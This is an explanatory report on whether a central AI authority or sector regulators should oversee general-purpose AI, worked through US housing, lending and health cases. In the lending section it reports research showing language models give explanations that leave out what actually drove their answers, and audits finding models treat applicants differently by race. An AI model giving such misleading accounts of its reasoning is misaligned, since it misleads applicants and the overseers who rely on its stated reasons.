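# Central AI authority or sector regulators: preemption between agencies and the loss of domain expertise in overseeing general-purpose AI

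## What has to be divided, and between which bodies

Governments mostly regulate field by field, with separate agencies for areas such as housing, credit, medicines and rivers, each with its own statutes and staff. Artificial intelligence fits this arrangement badly because a company can now sell one AI model into all of these fields. A sector regulator has legal responsibility for one field, while a central AI body has authority over AI itself, whatever field people use it in. Where a government has both, someone has to settle which body acts on what, and whether one may stop the other from acting.

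The power to stop another agency from acting is the contentious part. An office that can overrule a housing agency on a question about AI may know a great deal about AI but very little about housing, and it would then decide without the housing agency's expertise.

### One model, four customers

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a familiar chatbot, is an AI model that can do many different tasks and that companies build into many different products. The legal category goes back to the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces how other countries have since defined the term or avoided defining it.

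The developer trains and supplies the model, and the deployer, such as a lender or a hospital, uses it for a purpose. The developer may keep the model on its own servers and let customers send it text over a network connection, or it may publish the trained model for others to run themselves. Either way, the deployer adds its own components, such as written instructions, a link to its records and a screen for its staff. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls the finished arrangement a system and uses "model" for the trained core inside it. The distinction matters legally because a duty attached to the model falls on the developer, while a duty attached to the system can reach the deployer. Schwab and colleagues found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or something close to it, and half of them describe a model. Only four describe a system in the EU's sense, and many of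 the rest are unclear about which of the two they cover.

Suppose, then, that one developer sells the same model to four customers in the United States.

| Deployer | What the model does there | What a bad answer can do | Federal bodies with a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant-screening firm | Reads rental applications and court and credit records, and scores applicants for landlords | A family loses a flat for a reason the law forbids | Department of Housing and Urban Development |
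| Mortgage lender | Summarises loan files and recommends approval or refusal | The lender turns away a creditworthy applicant | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, bank supervisors |
| Hospital group | Answers patients' messages and drafts advice for clinicians | A patient stays at home with symptoms that needed a doctor | Food and Drug Administration, Department of Health and Human Services |
| Environmental consultancy | Drafts the documents a mining company needs for a permit | A permit goes through on papers that leave out a polluted stream | Environmental Protection Agency, the agency issuing the permit |

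Suppose the model reads Spanish less well than English. At the screening firm it misunderstands a former landlord's reference. At the lender it misses part of an applicant's income. At the hospital it mistakes a description of chest pain for indigestion, and at the consultancy it omits a resident's objection from the summary of public comments. The developer has one defect to repair, but the defect harms unrelated people who are protected by different laws. Nobody could judge how serious it is without knowing what the model is used for, and in that sense the risk of a general-purpose model depends on its use.

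Some risks do not depend on the use in this way. A model's ability to help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network develops when the developer trains it, and every product built on the model inherits that ability. Schwab and colleagues point out that no single application reveals such capabilities. They give the example of sexual images of children. The developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce them, wherever in the world the images later appear.

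Model-level oversight examines what a model can do and how its developer tested it. Use-level oversight examines what happens when a deployer uses the model for a particular purpose. An inspector at the developer's offices would not learn which families a tenant-screening firm had turned away, and a housing department reviewing those refusals would not learn whether the model can write a computer virus.

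### What a regulator has to know

People often defend sector regulators by appeal to their expertise, usually without saying what the expertise consists of. Domain expertise here means knowing the legal standard of harm in a field, holding the data that show the harm, and having a method to test for it. For the mortgage lender the parts look like this:

- Standard: a lender may not refuse credit because of an applicant's race.
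- Data: most mortgage lenders must report their applications and decisions to the government, loan by loan.
- Test: compare applicants with similar incomes, debts and credit histories, and see whether a gap between racial groups remains.

A body that lacks one of the parts can do little with the others. For example, a central AI body with first-rate engineers but no loan records could usefully test the model on invented applicants. It could not tell whether the lender's own decisions were lawful, because those also depend on the lender's instructions, cut-offs and loan officers. A bank examiner may hold every record and know the statute thoroughly, yet not know that the developer replaced the model in March, when the refusals began to change.

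Expertise and legal power are also separate things, and an agency can have either without the other.

### Two meanings of preemption

The subject here is preemption between agencies, a rule by which one body's authority stops, overrides or replaces that of another body of the same government. In American news about AI, "preemption" nearly always means that a federal statute displaces state laws.

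The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress published in March, addresses state AI laws and federal oversight in separate parts. In the final part, the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to keep states from regulating AI development. States would keep their general laws against fraud and for the protection of children and consumers, as well as their zoning laws and rules on their own use of AI. Two parts earlier, the White House asks Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to rely instead on existing regulators "with subject matter expertise" and on industry-led standards.

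A country can settle either question and leave the other open. Congress could override every state AI law without changing the housing department's powers, or leave the states free to regulate and let another federal office overrule the Food and Drug Administration. A House draft in June would have displaced state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). *The Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm McGuireWoods, notes that even that draft would have left in place many state rules on the use of AI, including those on health care and financial services. The main bills now under consideration would not displace stronger state laws. None of this decides which federal agency is responsible for the tenant-screening firm, but it can make that choice matter more, because if Congress removes a state's rule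 on tenant screening, the federal housing regulator may be the only one left.

Preemption between agencies can happen in several ways. A statute may give a central AI body sole authority over some matter, which ends a sector regulator's power there. A less visible way is central review, which requires an agency to clear its draft regulations with an outside office. The White House has reviewed American agencies' rules this way for decades, so a president can hold up a sector regulator's AI rule even if no AI regulator exists. The March recommendations reject a new rulemaking body but do not touch this older power.

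A legislature that does not want one body to displace another can choose shared jurisdiction, in which two or more agencies may act on the same conduct. This is already common. For example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department can both pursue a mortgage lender that discriminates. Legislatures usually protect an existing agency with a savings clause, a sentence in a statute that lists the existing powers it leaves untouched. Any division of work can leave a jurisdictional gap, meaning conduct that no agency has the legal power to reach. If the health regulators have power over the hospital group but not the developer, and no other agency can examine how the developer chose its training data, that choice falls in a gap, no matter how much the health regulators know about its effects on patients.

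### Where matters stand at the end of 2026

The March recommendations are not binding. An executive order of December 2025 called for them, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *White House Releases National Legislative Policy Framework for AI* (2026), and they set out what the administration would like Congress to pass. The White House also asks in them that the national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models, meaning those at or near the state of the art. The framework thus roughly divides oversight, with security agencies covering the capabilities of the most advanced models and sector regulators covering everyday uses.

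Events since then have mostly concerned the first half of that division. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with frontier developers before they release a model widely (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). In October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. The director of national intelligence chairs it, and its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts*). The FTC has a part in consumer credit, but none of the four leaders runs a housing, health or environmental agency.

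The task force's first results are voluntary pledges by six companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place a month later (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges set no date by which the auditors must finish. They also apply only to the models themselves, so they give auditors no reason to examine a particular use, such as the handling of a rental application.

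Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each set up a new regulator for advanced models in the Commerce Department, with power to block dangerous ones. But a general-purpose model need not be a frontier model, and the firm in the running example can score rental applications with an older, cheaper model. A law that covered only frontier models would leave that model to the housing department.

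The European Union has a central AI Office, which works beside the national authorities of the member states. The best source for the wider picture is a mapping by Schwab and colleagues, who read the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, up to 30 July 2026. They recorded every provision on general-purpose AI that dealt with risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or the reporting of serious incidents. They left out defence, as well as the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models. The mapping classes an instrument as sectoral if it governs one field of activity and includes AI provisions, and as horizontal if it is about AI as such. Of the 101 instruments, 25 are sectoral, and these contain 97 of the 382 provisions, about a quarter in both cases.

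The figure understates what sector regulators do because Schwab and colleagues counted only texts aimed at general-purpose AI or at risks specific to it. An ordinary law against discrimination in renting applies to the screening firm whatever software the firm uses, but it would not appear in their data. Housing is not among the nine sectors they list. Financial services have the most provisions, at 21, and health has eight, all from Singapore.

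The instruments name 144 bodies with some part in governing AI, and nearly four in five existed before they took on that role. Thirty-three are sector regulators, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators, five of which have no enforcement powers.

The financial material suggests that a government might regulate a new technology through existing agencies because they already have relationships with the firms involved. None of the five financial instruments is a statute, yet Schwab and colleagues class 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable, because the body issuing the advice also holds power over the firms that receive it. The supervisor has the firms on its register and talks to them routinely, so a firm that ignores the guidance can expect the supervisor to raise it at their next meeting. A new central AI body would have no such relationship with lenders. This explanation is plausible,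 but it is inferred from documents and a few interviews, and the researchers did not observe whether firms comply.

The sectoral provisions, however, have limited reach. Only 25 of the 97 apply to the companies that supply AI, and only four make the general-purpose model itself the object of evaluation. None of those four is enforceable. Every enforceable provision applies to a system already running inside an organisation that the regulator supervises.

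South Korea, for example, has a general AI statute that puts binding duties on developers, but at the time of the mapping neither the statute nor its implementing decree set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The only such reporting provision in the mapped instruments was in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, which call on financial companies to report at once any AI incident that could grow into a risk to the financial system. Under these instruments, if the four customers were in South Korea, the mortgage lender would have somewhere to report and the other three would not. Even the lender would probably not be expected to report a run of unfair refusals to Spanish speakers, since these would hardly threaten the financial system.

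In all twenty jurisdictions, each reporting duty also requires one organisation to report on its own affairs. Schwab and colleagues found no instrument that creates a body to combine the reports. If all four customers did report their trouble with Spanish, the reports would go to different offices, and nobody would have the job of noticing that they described the same fault.

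## Recognising discrimination in housing and lending

Three federal statutes determine whether a tenant-screening firm breaks the law when its model misreads a Spanish reference. Congress passed them between 1968 and 1974, long before anyone scored tenants with a language model.

| Statute | Duty | Who owes it | Federal enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act (1968) | Not to discriminate in renting, selling or financing a home | Landlords, sellers and mortgage lenders; courts disagree about screening firms | Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), Justice Department |
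| Fair Credit Reporting Act (1970) | To report accurately on people, and to tell them when a report has counted against them | Firms that compile reports, and the landlords and lenders who use them | FTC, Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), bank regulators |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Not to discriminate in any credit transaction, and to give reasons for a refusal | Lenders of all kinds | CFPB, bank regulators, FTC, Justice Department |

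The two anti-discrimination statutes both cover race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Fair Housing Act adds disability and familial status, which mostly means having children. The credit statute instead adds marital status, age and income from public assistance, as CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) sets out. A lender therefore may not mark an applicant down because her income comes from public assistance, but the Fair Housing Act does not stop a landlord from refusing everyone who pays with a housing voucher. Many states forbid such refusals under their own laws.

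The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires firms that sell reports on prospective tenants to follow reasonable procedures to ensure the reports are accurate, whatever the applicant's race. In 2023 TransUnion agreed to pay $15 million after the FTC and the CFPB accused its rental-screening business of passing on inaccurate eviction records.

The model's developer does not lend money, rent out flats or compile reports about applicants, so it probably falls outside all three statutes unless a court reads the Fair Housing Act broadly.

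### What a refused applicant learns

A lender that turns someone down must send an adverse-action notice, usually within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "Income insufficient for amount requested" is specific enough, but a statement that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not, because it doesn't tell her what she could correct or dispute.

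A landlord has to disclose much less. If a screening report contributed to the refusal, the landlord must name the firm that supplied it and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute its contents, but need not say what in the report counted against her.

A language model makes it harder for a lender to meet its duty to give accurate reasons. With a conventional credit score, an analyst can work out which factor lowered it. A language model will give a reason when asked, but that reason may have had little to do with its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in their prompts so that the correct answer was always the first option. The models became more likely to choose the first option, and their step-by-step explanations did not mention the pattern. A lender that copies such an explanation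 into a notice may be sending a false reason in good faith. The CFPB told lenders in 2022 that using complex algorithms did not excuse them from giving accurate reasons. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025 along with dozens of other documents, but the duty remains in the regulation.

A refusal notice can help an applicant spot a wrong record or a missed payslip, but it rarely reveals discrimination, because she sees only her own refusal. Someone has to compare many applicants to see a pattern.

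### Harm without intent

American law recognises two ways of proving discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race or another protected characteristic, including by deliberately using a stand-in such as a postcode. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. This doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that an employer could not require diplomas and test scores that kept out Black workers and had no proven connection with the job.

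This difference can decide a case involving a general-purpose model. Nobody at the developer, the screening firm or the lender intended the model to process Spanish poorly. If the law forbids only intentional discrimination, an applicant who loses a mortgage because of that flaw has at best a complaint about accuracy. If the law also covers disparate impact, she may have a discrimination claim, because the flaw mostly affects people of Hispanic origin.

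Under the rule that HUD adopted in 2013, a disparate-impact case has three stages:

1. The person complaining must show that a particular practice causes a disproportionate harm to a protected group.
2. The landlord or lender must then show that the practice is necessary to a substantial, legitimate interest, such as avoiding defaults.
3. The person complaining can still win by showing that another practice would serve that interest with less harm. Fair-lending specialists call this a less discriminatory alternative.

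In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but it held that a statistical disparity is not enough by itself. The claimant must also identify the policy that causes it.

To illustrate an analyst's method with invented numbers, suppose the mortgage lender has used the model on 1,000 white and 1,000 Hispanic applicants.

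| | White applicants approved | Hispanic applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Strong credit history | 630 of 700 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Weak credit history | 150 of 300 (50%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| All | 780 of 1,000 (78%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) |

The ratio of the overall approval rates is 56 / 78, or 0.72. In employment cases, federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look closer. Lending law has no fixed threshold, but an analyst would look closer here too.

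Part of the gap comes from credit history, since more of the Hispanic applicants in the example have a weak one. If the two groups had the same mix of histories, the Hispanic approval rate would be 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%. So 12 of the 22 percentage points come from credit history, and 10 points remain between applicants with similar histories. With this many applicants, chance would very rarely produce a gap that size.

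To find the cause, suppose the analyst reads the refused files and finds that the model often misses income on documents in Spanish. The lender tries translating these documents before the model processes them. Approvals for Hispanic applicants rise to 88% among those with strong credit histories and 47% among those with weak ones, or 634 of 1,000 overall. The ratio rises to 0.81, and the gap between similar applicants shrinks from 10 points to a little over 2. If defaults stay the same, the lender has a less discriminatory alternative and little excuse for refusing it. Suppose the lender also tries ignoring credit history, which raises the ratio to 0.9 but doubles defaults. The lender could reasonably reject that version because it no longer serves the purpose of the original.

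Each step involves a judgement that comes from knowing about lending. The hardest is choosing which factors to hold constant. A factor such as credit history may itself reflect earlier discrimination, but leaving it out would make a careful lender appear to discriminate. A central AI body without the loan files might find the reading error faster than a bank examiner, but it could not determine how many points of the gap the error explained.

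### Who holds the data

Mortgage lending is unusually easy to check for discrimination because the loan-by-loan records that lenders file with the government include each applicant's race. But the public version omits credit scores, which has mattered a good deal.

In *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021), Martinez and Kirchner of the news outlet The Markup analysed more than two million applications from public mortgage records. Lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than white applicants whose finances looked similar in those records. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo used the confidential records, which include credit scores and the recommendations of the automated underwriting systems that most lenders use. They found that risk factors explained most of the gap in refusals, and that factors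 missing even from their data accounted for some of the remaining one or two percentage points.

The second analysis better shows how lenders treat applicants with equal finances, and only people with access to the regulators' data could have done it. It does not settle whether the risk factors themselves are fair, which a disparate-impact case would go on to examine. Still, if fair-lending oversight moved to a body without those records, that body would probably make the same error as the journalists.

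Outside mortgages, lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race, so analysts estimate it from surname and address, a method known as proxy analysis. Even less data exists on rentals, because no federal agency collects the applications. HUD does not know who applied for which flat or who got it, so it relies on complaints and experiments.

### Paired testing

In a paired test, two people of different races, with matching incomes, jobs and rental histories on paper, ask the same agent about the same home. Each records what the agent offered, without knowing how the other was treated. One pair proves little, because an agent may treat people differently from day to day for unrelated reasons, but these random differences average out over thousands of pairs.

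HUD's last national study of this kind on race and ethnicity dates from 2012. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, ran more than 8,000 tests for it in 28 metropolitan areas. Agents mentioned 11.4% fewer available homes to Black renters than to equally qualified white renters, and showed them 4.2% fewer. For Hispanic renters the gaps were 12.5% and 7.5%, and for Black buyers they were 17.0% and 17.7%. Most testers got an appointment and met a polite agent, so a person shown fewer homes would normally not have known that anything was wrong.

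Testing is better at detecting discrimination by human gatekeepers than by software. Testers usually stop before a formal application, and they cannot easily get an invented identity past a firm that checks credit files and court records. The national study, now 14 years old, therefore measured how agents behaved and could not have detected bias in screening scores.

### Testing the models directly

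Researchers can test a language model for racial discrimination at very little cost by sending it applications that differ only in the applicant's race.

Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) gave language models 1,000 real applications from federal mortgage records, varying the stated race and credit score (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*). The models recommended refusal more often, and higher interest rates, for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher to be approved at the same rate. The gap was widest for weak applications. At a score of 640, the models approved about 95% of white applicants and fewer than 80% of Black applicants.

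Telling the model to use no bias in its decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. This is encouraging, and a deployer could add this instruction in an afternoon. But two lenders using the same model could also produce quite different outcomes if only one of them added it.

Steering, which means guiding people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of race, is a separate offence under the Fair Housing Act. In *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*, Liu, So and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-4 about 168,000 requests for housing recommendations in large American cities where most residents belong to minorities, varying what the prompt revealed about the person asking. The recommendations changed with the stated race, and in some of the cities the pattern looked like steering. Spotting this requires knowing who lives in each neighbourhood as well as seeing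 the model's answers.

Both audits used models that developers have since replaced several times, so their figures are out of date. Bias also does not always favour the same groups. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study, tested the company's model Claude 2 on 70 kinds of hypothetical decision, including ones on finance and housing. Without corrective instructions, the model tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour people over 60.

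A later experiment on hiring casts doubt on anti-bias instructions as an easy remedy. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions worked in simple test prompts. But when they added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% in favour of Black and female candidates. Results may differ in lending and letting, but a lender's real prompt is full of such details, and a test that leaves them out may well pass a model that discriminates in use. Bias in either direction would be unlawful disparate treatment if the lender knew of it and kept using the model.

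### Who noticed in the SafeRent case

In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat. She had a housing voucher, under which a public agency would pay much of the rent, and a long record of paying on time. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a score below the landlord's minimum. The management company refused her and told her it did not accept appeals.

She and another applicant sued in 2022, with lawyers from legal-aid and consumer groups. They argued that SafeRent's score relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and gave no weight to the voucher. Since Black and Hispanic people in the state were more likely to hold vouchers and to have low credit scores, the score hurt them disproportionately. They also cited Massachusetts law, which protects people from discrimination because they hold vouchers.

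SafeRent argued that it was not a landlord and made no rental decisions. In July 2023 the judge let the main claims proceed, after the Justice Department and HUD filed a statement supporting a broad reading of the Fair Housing Act. That same month, a federal trial judge in Connecticut found CoreLogic, whose screening business became SafeRent, not liable under the Act because the landlord had made the decision. The law on suppliers was therefore unsettled, even for a company whose whole business is screening tenants.

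SafeRent settled in November 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay about $2.3 million and, for five years, to stop scoring applicants with housing vouchers unless a fair-housing organisation validated the score.

An applicant and her lawyers found this harm, and the federal agencies joined once the case was under way. The lawyers knew enough about housing to see that a voucher makes old credit-card debt a poor guide to whether the landlord will get the rent. An engineer could have confirmed that the software worked as designed without asking about vouchers.

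Private non-profit groups handle the vast majority of housing discrimination complaints in the United States, according to the *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) from the National Fair Housing Alliance, their umbrella organisation, which has an interest in this claim. Together with the Justice Department, the groups processed 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before. More than 55% were about disability. These totals exclude complaints to HUD and state agencies because, for the first time since the series began in 1996, HUD and the Justice Department refused to share their data.

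NFHA argues that the fall does not mean less discrimination, and reports that cuts in federal money had forced some groups to close for a time and most to reduce their services. HUD then tried to overhaul the grant programme that pays for much of their work. In August 2026 a judge blocked the plan, which would have defunded more than 100 such groups (Glover, 2026, *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling*). The court found that HUD had not justified the change (Williams, 2026, *Judge blocks HUD overhaul of fair housing grants*). HUD thus relies partly on organisations outside the government to recognise harm, and a budget decision can stop their work as effectively as a statute.

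### How the agencies gave up the standard

On 23 April 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and required every agency to review its rules with the attorney general. The order was not about AI, and no AI office was involved.

Bank regulators and the Justice Department were early to pull back from disparate impact. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed references to it from its guidance and postponed its upcoming fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funding, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact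 Liability* (2026).

The CFPB went furthest. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had contained an "effects test" since 1977. On 22 April 2026 the bureau published a final rule that deleted the test and declared that the statute does not recognise disparate impact. It also removed a comment that let applicants challenge neutral factors in a credit-scoring system, the passage closest to the use of AI in lending. About 64,500 people and organisations had commented on the draft, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on 21 July, but the bureau had already stopped pursuing disparate impact in practice. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau told Congress in the spring that its fair-lending work now looked for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate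 impact* (2026) reports that the FTC also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

HUD's change is still a proposal. The department first sent a final rule to the White House for review in August 2025 (Blackwell and Springer, 2025, *HUD Sends Disparate Impact Rule Changes to OMB*). In January 2026, however, it published a draft that would delete its disparate-impact regulations and leave the subject to the courts (HUD, 2026). In February, NFHA and its allies urged the department to keep the regulations (NFHA, 2026, *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard*). In August, a supplementary notice extended the proposal to the department's rules for recipients of its funding, with comments on that addition accepted until 9 October (HUD, 2026).

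HUD cannot abolish disparate impact by deleting a regulation, because the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act itself allows such claims. Tenants and mortgage applicants could still sue, since the Act also covers home loans. The risk for mortgage lenders remains "very much alive", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The CFPB's rule will mainly affect credit cards, personal loans, most car loans and some business credit. If the lender in the running example used the same model for car loans, the CFPB would no longer treat the model's trouble with Spanish as discrimination.

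HUD would lose an agreed way of recognising the harm. Its investigators would have no test of their own to apply to a screening score. The National Apartment Association tells its landlord members that the department has already put intentional-discrimination cases first and revoked some of its guidance. The mortgage records would still be there, and so would the staff who know how to analyse them, unless they leave. But an analyst who finds the 10-point gap in the worked example no longer has a violation to report to the people who bring the bureau's cases.

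Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. NFHA and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington on 27 May. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) explains that one plaintiff, BLDS, provides statistical analysis to banks and government bodies, and another, SolasAI, develops software. Part of the expertise in this field is therefore in private firms. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) finds it noteworthy that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027, and the loser will probably appeal. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October.

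States may fill some of the gap. In September, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil-rights protections in housing and lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict rules (American Banker, *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*).

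### The case for the changes

The legal argument is strongest for credit. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court relied on wording in the Fair Housing Act that refers to the consequences of an action. The CFPB points out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such wording and forbids discrimination "on the basis of" listed characteristics. The old effects test rested entirely on legislative history. A 1976 Senate report explicitly named *Griggs* as a guide for applying the Act, but courts now give such reports much less weight than the text. The Supreme Court has not settled the point, and according to Consumer Finance Monitor, the present majority may well side with the bureau.

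HUD makes a narrower argument. Since the 2024 decision *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a HUD regulation on disparate impact cannot bind a judge and may lag behind the case law. The department has also issued three rules on the subject since 2013, one of which a court blocked before it took effect, and this has given landlords little predictability.

According to the executive order, disparate-impact liability creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. The CFPB worries that fear of lawsuits may lead lenders to consider race when they design their policies, which the statute forbids, or to avoid cheaper and better methods. One industry commenter added that lenders have every incentive to find creditworthy borrowers, whatever their race.

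The complaint about presumptions is exaggerated, because claimants must identify a policy and lenders can justify it. The worry about race-conscious design is more serious. In the worked example, the lender compared versions of its system by how many Hispanic applicants each approved, and a critic could say that it considered ethnicity in its decision. But the version it chose was better at reading documents, and the lender would not have found the defect without looking at results by group. Its commercial incentive did not lead it to the defect, because a lender never learns how a loan it refused would have turned out.

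Opponents told the CFPB that disparate impact matters more as lenders adopt AI, because complex systems can discriminate without anyone intending it. The bureau replied that "policy cannot override the law". That is a fair answer to a request that the bureau rewrite a statute. It leaves Congress to decide whether the law should cover unintended harms, which models will make more common.

### The supplier out of reach

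Even a regulator with a clear standard and good data may be unable to find the cause of discrimination. If the cause is a defect in the model, someone needs the power to question the company that built it.

A 1962 statute lets federal bank regulators examine companies that perform services for banks, including technology firms, though they have mostly used this power on firms that process payments and accounts. The CFPB can supervise service providers to the lenders it oversees. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises member-owned lenders called credit unions, lacks this authority. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, recommended in 2015 that Congress consider granting the NCUA this authority. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report on the use of AI in finance, the GAO repeated the recommendation and warned that credit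 unions were relying more on outside suppliers for AI.

HUD has no examiners who routinely visit landlords, screening firms or the AI developers that supply them. It can investigate a complaint or open a case on its own initiative, but only if the Fair Housing Act covers the firm.

Suppose a bank and a credit union in the same town both buy the model, and both begin refusing creditworthy Hispanic applicants after the developer's March update. The bank's supervisor could, in principle, examine the developer to find out what changed. The credit union's supervisor could tell the credit union to ask the developer and, if the developer declined to answer, advise it to find another supplier.

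## Recognising harm to patients

A woman writes in Spanish to the hospital group's message service about pressure in her chest. The model responds as if she has indigestion and suggests that she stay at home and take an antacid. A borrower who is refused a loan at least receives a notice, but she receives nothing to tell her that something went wrong. If she gets worse, she will probably go to the nearest emergency department, where the staff may treat her heart attack without learning about the software's advice. A public chatbot on her phone could have given her the same answer with no hospital involved.

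Patients can sue the hospital for malpractice, states license its doctors, and if it takes federal money it may not discriminate by national origin. The main regulator of the software itself is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires a reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective. Unlike in lending, nobody has to show that one group fared worse than another, so a tool that gives everyone equally bad advice about chest pain fails this standard.

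### When software is a medical device

The FDA can demand evidence about software only if the software is a medical device, which mainly means a product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA works out the intended use from the objective intent of the company responsible for the product, as shown by what the company claims and how it designs and distributes the product. A flat wooden stick is a medical device if a company sells it for examining throats, but not if it is sold for ice lollies.

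This test suits products designed for one use, but a general-purpose model can be put to thousands. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for the agency's advisers, accepts that developers do not generally intend such models as devices. A company that builds a medical product on one may well be making a device, and is then responsible for the whole product. Yet it may not be able to find out how the developer trained the model or control when the developer changes it.

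Without the intended-use test, the FDA would have authority over search engines and encyclopaedias, since people diagnose themselves with both. EU device law has a similar test. The drawback is that a company can disclaim a medical purpose while millions of people use its product for one.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of its chatbot devoted to health questions, on 7 January 2026. Users can connect their medical records, and OpenAI's terms exclude diagnosis and treatment, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. Martin (2026), a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that the service's intended use plainly includes diagnosing from symptoms, and that the FDA should be obliged to act against it as an unregulated device. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, had told Fox Business that companies whose software simply provides information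 need no FDA regulation (Fox Business, *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*). He said of ChatGPT and Google, "we're not going to outrun that lion" (MeriTalk, *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*).

Martin's argument is fairly strong for ChatGPT Health, because the FDA's test covers design as well as words and OpenAI designed the service to advise people how soon to see a clinician. It is much weaker for an ordinary chatbot that happens to be asked about chest pain.

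### What the FDA leaves unreviewed

In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. One kind supports the decisions of health professionals. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), whose current version dates from 29 January, the agency explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
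2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

The hospital group's model therefore performs a device function when it answers patients directly, but it might not when it drafts advice on a non-urgent matter for a nurse to check. Urgency matters because the FDA considers that a professional under time pressure cannot properly review the basis for the advice. The FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion.

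An official said at a town hall in March that a language model can meet the fourth condition if it lets the professional review its reasons well enough (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). This is a generous reading, because a language model's stated reasons can be unreliable. The nurse can check that a cited guideline exists and fits the patient, but she cannot easily check what the model overlooked.

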